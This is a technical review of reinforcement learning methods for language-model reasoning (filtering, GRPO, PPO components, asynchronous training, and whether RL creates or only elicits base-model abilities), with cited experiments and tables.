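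Filtering can also be improved by choosing better among the correct samples. In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) score each sample by adding up the entropy at its most uncertain 0.5% of tokens, which often mark difficult decisions. Filtered fine-tuning worked better on the highest-scoring correct samples than on randomly chosen correct ones. Their RL version still includes randomly chosen wrong samples to expose the model to a variety of errors.

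### Filtering with a minus sign

Zhu and colleagues' two kinds of training have the same goal. Training only on correct samples maximizes p, the total probability of correct answers, while training only on wrong samples minimizes 1 − p, which is equivalent. Both methods therefore follow ∇p on average if the samples are fresh. In the one-number policy with p = 0.375, the five wrong samples contribute 5 × 0.375/8 = 0.234, the same as the three correct ones. Weighted-REINFORCE has the same average direction because it only changes the relative weight of these two equal terms.

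In this sense, learning from wrong answers is filtering with the sign of the update reversed. The large differences between the trained models must come from noise in finite batches, reused samples, clipping or the way the optimizer scales its steps. Noise is a likely cause because, at a pass rate of 0.9, training only on correct samples reinforces the incidental wording of 90% of the samples, while training only on wrong samples changes the probability of the other 10%. At a pass rate of 0.1, the proportions are reversed, and training only on wrong samples becomes the noisier method.

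GRPO automatically adjusts the balance between correct and incorrect samples, because subtracting the mean reward gives each sample of the rarer kind a larger weight. In practice, training on both kinds therefore gives a less noisy estimate of much the same update direction as filtering, and often preserves more of the variety in the model's outputs.

The penalties, however, move probability towards alternatives the model already favours rather than supplying new behaviour. Zhu and colleagues likewise conclude that they refine existing knowledge. So when a developer tries to make a disposition such as flattery rarer, the model's existing preferences largely determine what replaces it. The penalties could contribute to new behaviour only indirectly, by giving later updates a greater variety of samples.

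## What the critic, clipping and normalisation add

Besides learning from wrong answers, PPO and GRPO use importance ratios, clipping and often a KL penalty. PPO also has a critic, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Researchers designed most of these parts for policies that start from random weights, where gradients are noisy and one large update can ruin the policy. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argued that a pretrained language model needs few of them, because it already puts most of its probability on a handful of plausible next tokens. Later experiments mostly support this for short runs on fresh samples. In long runs, or when the samples come from an older copy of the model, training can fail without some of these parts.

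### The critic

In classical RL, the final reward may depend on hundreds of random actions, so it is a noisy measure of any one of them. A critic reduces the noise by predicting the reward at every step. In PPO, a setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how far the algorithm relies on these predictions.

At λ = 0, a step's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction, which was +0.20 for the correct step in sample 4 of the 17 × 24 example and −0.55 for the slip. The correct step gets credit, but the update is biased if the critic is inaccurate. At λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before the step. The reward was 0 and the predictions were 0.40 and 0.60, so the advantages are −0.40 for the correct step and −0.60 for the slip. Even the correct step gets a negative advantage here, but averaged over many samples, the update points in the right direction whatever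 the critic predicts.

Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards from a model of human preferences. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily at lower settings, which rely more on the critic for step-by-step credit. They then compared PPO with methods that treat the whole answer as one action. The table shows the percentage of each method's answers that GPT-4 preferred to reference answers.

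| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| PPO with λ = 1, no ratios or clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, best of 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |

REINFORCE, which has no critic, beat PPO in all three comparisons. RLOO, which compares each sample with the mean reward of the others for the same prompt, did better still. RAFT, the filtering method, came within 0.8 to 4.7 points of RLOO. But when Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward scores, RAFT lost more reward than RLOO, because it trains only on the top-ranked sample and noise can change which sample that is.

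PPO's score with the Llama model probably understates what the method can do. The PPO-trained model's dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO, so the run seems to have had a problem that using a critic doesn't necessarily cause.

The answers in these experiments were also short. A good critic may be worth training for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that VAPO outperforms both GRPO and DAPO on long reasoning. VAPO is a form of PPO that trains the critic in advance and adapts λ to the length of the answer.

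### Importance ratios and clipping

Importance ratios (a token's new probability divided by its old one) and clipping both deal with samples from an older policy. When the current policy generated the samples, every ratio is 1 and the gradient of PPO's objective is the plain policy gradient. Ratios and clipping therefore matter only to the extent that the policy has changed since it generated the samples. The policy changed slowly in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, where clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and removing it slightly raised the reward.

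In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues tested the same idea on mathematics. They trained LoRA adapters for three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, sampling eight answers per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point, and following the required format earned another 0.1. One version of GRPO kept the group-based advantages and the KL penalty but dropped the ratios and clipping. The table gives average percentage accuracy over five English-language mathematics benchmarks.

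| Method | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6 | 20.1 | 37.3 |
| GRPO without ratios and clipping | 26.5 | 20.2 | 38.3 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 19.8 | 35.7 |
| RAFT, best of 8 samples | 8.7 | 19.0 | 36.0 |
| REINFORCE, raw rewards | 22.6 | 19.0 | 30.9 |

The simpler version matched GRPO on all three models. Its lead of up to one point means little, because AMC 2023, one of the five benchmarks, has only 40 problems, so a single problem changes the average by half a point. On Chinese mathematics and on science questions, the simpler version led by 3 to 5 points with the Qwen models and trailed by 2 to 4 points with Llama. Carrino and colleagues don't report how many updates GRPO made from each batch. If it made only one update per batch, the two versions were the same algorithm and all the differences between their scores are noise.

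Removing the baseline hurt performance more. With raw rewards, the larger Qwen model ended below the 32.8% it had scored before training. The likely cause is the extra noise in the updates, since a baseline doesn't change their average direction. However, this version also left out the division by the standard deviation.

The smallest model fell below its starting score of 19.8% in both versions that ignored negative feedback. The format reward may have contributed. RAFT keeps the best of eight samples even if all eight are wrong, so it can train on a wrong answer in the right format. The positive-only version has the same weakness, because a well-formatted wrong answer scores above average in a group with no correct ones. GRPO also rewards such answers in those groups, but it penalizes them whenever another sample is correct. On the two larger models, filtering trailed GRPO by only 1.1 and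 1.3 points.

These experiments removed the ratios and the clipping together. Removing only the clipping is riskier, because a token whose probability has risen tenfold then gets ten times the weight. This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that their filter did worse with unclipped importance weights than with no weights.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty addresses a problem specific to learned rewards. A reward model is accurate only for texts similar to those it trained on, and a policy that moves far from them can earn high scores for bad answers. Ahmadian and colleagues note that without a penalty the model's text becomes less coherent. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rule-based verifier removes this concern, because it can check whether an answer is 408 no matter how unusual the reasoning before it is. Dropping the penalty also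 saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

The argument is weaker for verifiers that accept many wrong answers, such as a small set of public tests for a program. Developers have trained models successfully without the penalty, at least for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues left it out of their main runs, the longest of which used 100,000 GPU-hours.

### Dividing by length and by the standard deviation

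GRPO's division by answer length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Liu and colleagues add that it also reinforces each token of a short correct answer more strongly than each token of a long one. The model therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" reports that several popular open-source versions of PPO divide each response's loss by its length, as GRPO does, although PPO's published formula doesn't. Some of these versions are older than GRPO. The paper suggests that programmers may have carried the division over from pre-training code, where every training text fills a context of the same length, so dividing by the length treats all texts alike.

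Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' corrected method, removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. With this change, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer, while accuracy stayed about the same.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates 6,000 prompts, each with its own adjustable pass rate, to isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO brought the hardest quarter of the prompts to an average pass rate of 0.99 within 150 steps and moved relatively faster on very hard and very easy prompts than Dr. GRPO. In a real network, where prompts share weights, the effect on accuracy seems small. Khatri and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, by that of the whole batch, or not at all, and all three versions performed similarly. But they measured the average pass rate, so they could have missed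 a change in pass@k like the one Tajwar and colleagues found when they reweighted prompts.

### The final level and the speed of learning

Small experiments can't show whether a method will still be ahead after a much longer run. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They tracked the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted a curve to each run:

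pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited computation. M is the computation at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A change that affects only M or B alters how fast the run learns but not the pass rate it approaches. Three repeated runs gave values of A within about 0.015 of each other.

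The fitted values for four runs of their final recipe, ScaleRL, show why the two must be kept apart.

| Run | Final pass rate (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made 97% of its eventual gain after 16,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run only 66%. A developer who stopped there would choose the smaller batch, although the larger one ends higher. The two runs also lost entropy at nearly the same rate, so entropy alone does not predict how well a model will do.

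Among the changes to the algorithm, increasing numerical precision produced the largest measured gain. The software that generates samples and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities. Using 32-bit arithmetic for the last layer in both raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

The form of clipping also changed the final level. If the probability of a token in a correct sample rises from 0.10 to 0.13, exceeding a clipping limit of 20%, PPO and GRPO ignore the token. CISPO, a method from MiniMax, keeps it and weights its gradient by the ratio of the new probability to the old, here 1.3, up to a cap. CISPO reached a much higher final level than DAPO's clipping, and caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave much the same results. With DAPO, the final level rose as the clipping limit increased and then fell again.

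These effects shrank once the other improvements were in place. Khatri and colleagues started from ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. The runs reached final levels within 0.02 of each other and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO's clipping, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Several parts therefore seem to protect against the same instability, so each matters less when the others are present. Higher precision still helped the larger Scout model, so a part that looks redundant in one setting may be needed in another.

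Instability often appeared late. The GRPO-like baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers were hitting the length limit, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000. Small experiments such as Carrino and colleagues' could not have detected this. The study included no version that trains only on correct samples, so it does not settle how filtering would scale. It also did not test a critic.

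Long training runs do not always need a complicated method. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models with standard GRPO, fixed settings and no KL penalty. Their only addition was a higher limit, 28%, on increases in a token's probability. The first model improved smoothly for more than 4,000 steps and averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks. ProRL-V2, which trained the same starting model in nine stages with about twice the computation, averaged 53.1%. The second model reached 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for a method that gave the model partial solutions as hints.

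He et al. found that two common additions made their first model worse. A penalty for overlong answers lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 55% to 50%, and also adding a more lenient verifier lowered it to 45%. They kept clipping and GRPO's normalization, so their results are evidence against complicated schedules and extra rewards, but not against the core parts of PPO.

### Stale samples and mismatched software

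Clipping and ratios matter most when training is asynchronous. Answers vary widely in length, and a system that waits for the longest one in each batch leaves hardware idle. Asynchronous systems keep generating answers while the model trains, so some of the samples come from an older version of the model. In Khatri and colleagues' preferred system, the sampler receives new weights after every update, even halfway through an answer. This system reached about the same final performance as one that alternates between sampling and training, with much less computation. Letting the trainer run up to four or eight updates ahead of the sampler worked equally well.

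Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much staleness GRPO can tolerate. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, varying the learning rate and how often the sampler was refreshed. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes. For example, if training is stable up to a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ with a refresh every 8 updates, it is stable only up to about 1 × 10⁻⁶ with a refresh every 16.

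Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A run whose reward has risen for a long time may therefore still collapse. GRPO's objective in these runs included both clipping and a KL penalty, and neither prevented the collapse. Plain filtering should be less likely to collapse, because supervised training on old correct answers has a fixed set of texts as its target. It will probably make slower progress, as in Chaudhry's experiment.

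*Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that clipping offers so little protection because it stops a sampled token from pushing the policy further once its ratio passes the limit, but doesn't limit the change in the policy as a whole. It proposes a tighter limit for the tokens with the largest mismatch. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) takes the simpler approach of discarding samples that are too old. On six mathematics benchmarks, this improved learning over unfiltered asynchronous training while keeping its time savings.

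Even a sample from the current weights may not be on-policy, because the sampling and training software can give the same token different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this mismatch from the change caused by updating the weights. Suppose the sampling software gives a token a probability of 0.100, the training software gives it 0.110 with the same weights, and a few updates raise that to 0.132. The mismatch ratio is 1.1 and the update ratio is 1.2, for a total of 1.32. Standard clipping handles only the update ratio, so the mismatch needs its own correction.

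Such small differences can ruin a run. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes sampling software that reproduces the training software's probabilities exactly. Through comparisons with this reference, the paper identifies the mismatch alone as a significant trigger of collapse.

The best correction depends on the source of the error. Numerical differences stay roughly constant during training, while the error from old weights grows with each update until the next refresh. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares importance ratios with score centering, another correction that works on each sampled token. Score centering alone worked best when the sampler used low-precision weights. It fell behind when the sampler received new weights only every 64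 steps, and training then needed the importance ratios as well.

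## What the base model could already do

A training algorithm that does more than filter may still only increase how often the model does what its base model did occasionally. Many researchers think most RLVR so far has had this result. Their main evidence is that base models, given enough attempts, solve at least as many problems as RL-trained models.

### Where base models overtake RL-trained ones

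*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics tests mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Each base model and its RL-trained version got the same prompt, without worked examples, and wrote up to 1,024 answers per problem.

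The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on programming and image questions. It also held on Chaudhry's counting task, where the base model solved 98.0% of problems within 64 attempts and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%.

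To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The results, in percent, were as follows:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
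| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 on the training problems quadrupled, yet the model solved slightly fewer of them within 256 attempts. On new problems, most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Yue and colleagues also tried PPO and four other algorithms. Models trained with these solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the new problems within 256 attempts, so the choice of algorithm had little effect on how many problems the model could solve.

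On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model hadn't, but failed to solve four that the base model had.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the trained model's answers were under the base model, averaged over tokens. The answers were about as likely as the base model's own most typical ones, though this check covered only two problems. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This recovered only a little of the loss, so lower entropy explains only part of it.

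By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers stayed well above its base model at every k. The test can therefore detect an expansion in what a model can solve when new information comes from outside the model.

### Sharpening the base model without training

If RL mostly makes the base model's likely answers more likely, sampling differently from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from the *power distribution*, in which the probability of each complete answer is proportional to its base-model probability raised to a power α. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no verifier, so it helps only if the base model's more likely answers tend to be correct.

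Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose an answer can begin with word A, which leads to one continuation, or word B, which leads to two. The complete answer starting with A has a probability of 0.4, and the two starting with B have 0.3 each. At α = 4, the power distribution begins with A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete answer. Sampling at the equivalent temperature begins with B 84% of the time, because it sharpens the first-word probabilities, which are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

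Exact sampling from the power distribution would require a sum over all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method for sampling from distributions that are hard to compute:

1. The sampler extends the answer by a block of 192 tokens.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it.
3. It divides the new version's probability under the power distribution by the old version's, and corrects for how readily it would have proposed each.
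4. It accepts the new version if the result is above 1, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the result.
5. After ten rewriting attempts, it moves on to the next block.

This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table compares percent accuracy with one final answer per problem. MATH500 is a sample of 500 MATH test problems, and HumanEval tests programming. The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics.

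| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

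On MATH500, power sampling achieved about 87% of GRPO's gain with both Qwen models. Lowering the temperature alone achieved 67% of the gain with the mathematics model and 54% with the other, so much of GRPO's gain here came from less random sampling. The Phi results are weak evidence about RL, because that GRPO run barely improved mathematics and damaged programming. With several attempts per problem, power sampling beat GRPO on MATH500, and it matched the base model when the number of attempts was large. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) later used a method that rewrites mainly where the model is uncertain, which reached 75.8% on MATH500 with the mathematics model and ran up to 12.6 times faster.

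The method did much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three base models, each with an RL-trained counterpart. On MATH500, it beat ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of RL's gain. That share is far below Karan and Du's, partly because ordinary sampling here already used a temperature of 0.6.

On AIME problems, power sampling brought no consistent gain. With it, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 16.7% on the 2024 contest and 20.4% on the 2025 contest, compared with 20.0% and 23.3% when it chose the most likely token at every step. The share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12% to 22%. Perhaps the sampler fails to reach the power distribution when answers are long, which would make this test weaker evidence about sharpening itself.

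### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues then let an RL-trained model choose some of the tokens in the base model's answers. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. The base model sampled as usual unless these differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, and there they used the RL model's token. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen3-4B-Base on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

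| Procedure | Pass@1 | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's likeliest token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, with the RL model's token wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The result for "Alright", the word the RL model usually starts with, is good evidence for reweighting. A fixed word contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to solve the extra problems, even if it took RL to find a useful opening.

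The 90.5% is weaker evidence, because the borrowed choices come from the RL-trained model. An answer in this experiment averages about 6,200 tokens, so it contains roughly 250 borrowed choices, each made in light of everything written before it. A chess master who corrected one in 25 of a beginner's moves could transform the beginner's results without showing that the beginner would have found those moves. The experiment shows that RL's useful changes are concentrated in a small fraction of tokens. Whether the base model could have made the same choices depends on how much probability it assigned to them, individually and in combination.

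Simple rules did not reproduce the RL model's choices. The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But forcing the word into the base model's answers at fixed kinds of places lowered accuracy to 4.5%. In a set of successful answers, about three quarters of the tokens borrowed from the RL model were ordinary changes of wording, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

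The mixed procedure also complicates Yue and colleagues' conclusion. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the RL model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance (the 95% interval is −0.3 to 10.7 points), but its lead over the RL model probably isn't. An RL-trained model can therefore contain useful choices that its own pass@256 doesn't reflect, because its samples are too similar.

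### Training on meaningless rewards

Some RL gains appear even when the reward carries no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24 points. The random rewards could not have taught the model any mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities it already had.

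According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, one visible change was that the share of answers that reason with program code rose from about 65% to more than 90% as accuracy also rose.

Random rewards should not favour any style on average, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the drift to clipping. With a 20% limit on the relative increase in probability, a token that starts at 0.05 stops contributing once it passes 0.06. A token that starts at 0.90 never reaches the limit, because its probability would have to pass 1.08. Clipping can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy.

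Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the related hypothesis that meaningless rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers.

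The effect of random rewards depends heavily on the model. *Checking the Checkers* notes that they helped Llama and OLMo2 models little or made them worse, and that even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Some later work finds gains outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes them to the starting model and the prompt, and proposes using random-reward training to measure what a model can achieve without feedback on correctness.

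The untrained model's score may also have understated its ability. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same research, describes a meaningless prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat a prompt with worked examples before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

These findings are strong evidence of reweighting in one model on one benchmark, but only weak evidence that RL in general works this way. They also matter for the earlier comparisons between filtering and GRPO. Xiong and colleagues got the closest results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model in which many different training signals bring out much the same ability. That could explain part of the near tie, but not all of it, because the methods were also close with Llama.

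### What pass@k counts

A correct final answer among hundreds of samples may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times on each problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. A base model with more varied answers has more chances to guess correctly than an RL-trained model that keeps giving the same answer.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was getting answers right by luck. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that it could occasionally answer without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked similar. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems the base model solved. It had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME. Programs are harder to get right by luck because they must pass every test, and the base models overtook the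 RL-trained ones on programming problems too.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, came to a different conclusion with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K samples has both the right answer and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RL.

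The base model caught up with the RL-trained model on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but on the stricter measure the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended. RL made less difference on MATH500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon found valid solutions, and it didn't help on Minerva.

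Wen and colleagues explain why rewarding only the final answer can favour sound reasoning. GRPO reinforces sound reasoning, like any other feature of a response, if it leads to the right answer more often than the alternative. Suppose 30% of a large group of samples contain sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20%. The average advantage is then +1.00 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for flawed reasoning.

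This explanation is consistent with the reweighting view, because it describes a shift from flawed reasoning to sound reasoning that the model already produces. The gap at K = 1,024 is stronger evidence against that view, but it depends on an automated judge and on one pair of models. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judgments by hand and acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

A model's answer also may not depend on its reasoning, even when the reasoning looks good. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut the reasoning short at successive points and measured how much the final answer changed. After RLVR, the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of the tasks, even though accuracy generally rose. Its influence reliably increased only on tasks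 where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

The sampling settings also affect which problems the base model can solve. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that, at each step, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a solution needs a token outside that set, the base model can't produce that solution, however many samples it draws. RL may only have to raise the token's probability from 3% to 10% to make the solution possible. Separately, even if a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its pass rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

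### The support argument

A theoretical argument seems to avoid these difficulties. The *support* of a policy is the set of answers it gives a probability above zero. RL can reward only answers that the policy samples, and the policy can sample only answers in its support, so RL would never teach a model to produce an answer that its base model could not.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model's support contains every finite text unless sampling is restricted. This includes correct proofs of theorems that the model has no practical chance of proving, so a limit set by the support excludes nothing and does not show what RL is unable to do.

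Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right with independent probability 0.5. A complete solution then has a probability of 0.5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, and a developer would need around 10¹⁵ samples to see one. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.95, a complete solution has a probability of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and nine samples give a better than even chance of at least one correct solution.

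Strictly speaking, this is only reweighting, as is a rise from 40% to 80% on an easy problem, but it makes the solution practical to find. Training can start before the model has found a complete solution to the longer problem. The base model solves problems with only five such steps about 3% of the time, which is often enough for RL or filtering to make the steps more reliable.

The example also shows a limit of Yue and colleagues' measurement of surprise. A base model may assign a high probability to each step of a solution and still almost never produce all 50 steps together.

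Wu and colleagues counted the problems that each model solved at least once in a fixed number of attempts. They used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts on most mathematics problems and between 1,024 and 16,384 on other tasks. The starting models had often been trained further after pre-training, for example on a stronger model's answers.

| RL-trained model | Solved by both | Only by the RL-trained model | Only by the starting model | By neither |
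|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. Chance would produce some of both, but in roughly equal numbers if RL had left the pass rates unchanged. The starting models give more varied answers, so lucky guesses may explain some of the difference. The largest group by far is the problems that both models solve, and RL often makes a large practical difference on these. On a graph-colouring task, for example, ProRL raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, although both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

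Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of mathematics problems, once with RL and once with supervised training on worked solutions. Supervised training kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four. On Minerva, the RL model scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but the supervised model scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). So the base model could have learned to solve more problems than it did in this RL run.

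### What a model can reach on a practical budget

A language model can in principle produce any text, so Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose asking what it can produce on a practical budget of samples, search and training. They call the set of behaviours it can reach this way its *accessible support*. Training is *elicitation* if it only makes behaviour within that set more reliable, and *creation* if it adds new behaviour to the set. Both supervised training and RL can do either.

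Their argument starts from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's base-model probability by exp(reward/β). They describe this in the language of physics, where a system that minimizes its free energy balances low energy against disorder. High reward plays the part of low energy, and closeness to the base model plays the part of disorder. For two answers, A and B, the formula gives

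log(new odds of A against B) = log(old odds) + (reward of A − reward of B)/β

A rare answer becomes more likely than a common one only if its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds its initial disadvantage in log-probability. As β falls past that point, behaviour can change suddenly, even though training has only reweighted answers the base model could already produce.

The formula also makes "only reweighting" a testable claim. Even the factor of 72 billion that follows from *DeepSeekMath*'s KL penalty would raise the pass rate on the 50-step problem from 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ to only about 0.006%. If a model trained with that penalty solved the problem 8% of the time, it would have done better than the ideal reweighting of its base model's answers to that prompt. This is possible because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so practice on shorter problems can help with longer ones.

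Li and Liu distinguish behaviour that the model already shows reliably, behaviour that appears only in repeated sampling, and behaviour behind a barrier of several unlikely steps. The 50-step solution is behind such a barrier. Ordinary RL can amplify the rare behaviour, but getting past a barrier usually takes something more, such as search, tools, interaction or new information. Reweighting can't explain how a model acquires behaviours that the base model has effectively no chance of producing.

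Their proposal does not specify a number of attempts, and the answer can depend on it. If a problem has a pass rate of 0.1%, a training run that draws 16 samples for it will usually find no correct solution, but a test that draws 8,192 is very likely to find one. A claim that RL created or only elicited an ability therefore needs to include the number of attempts.

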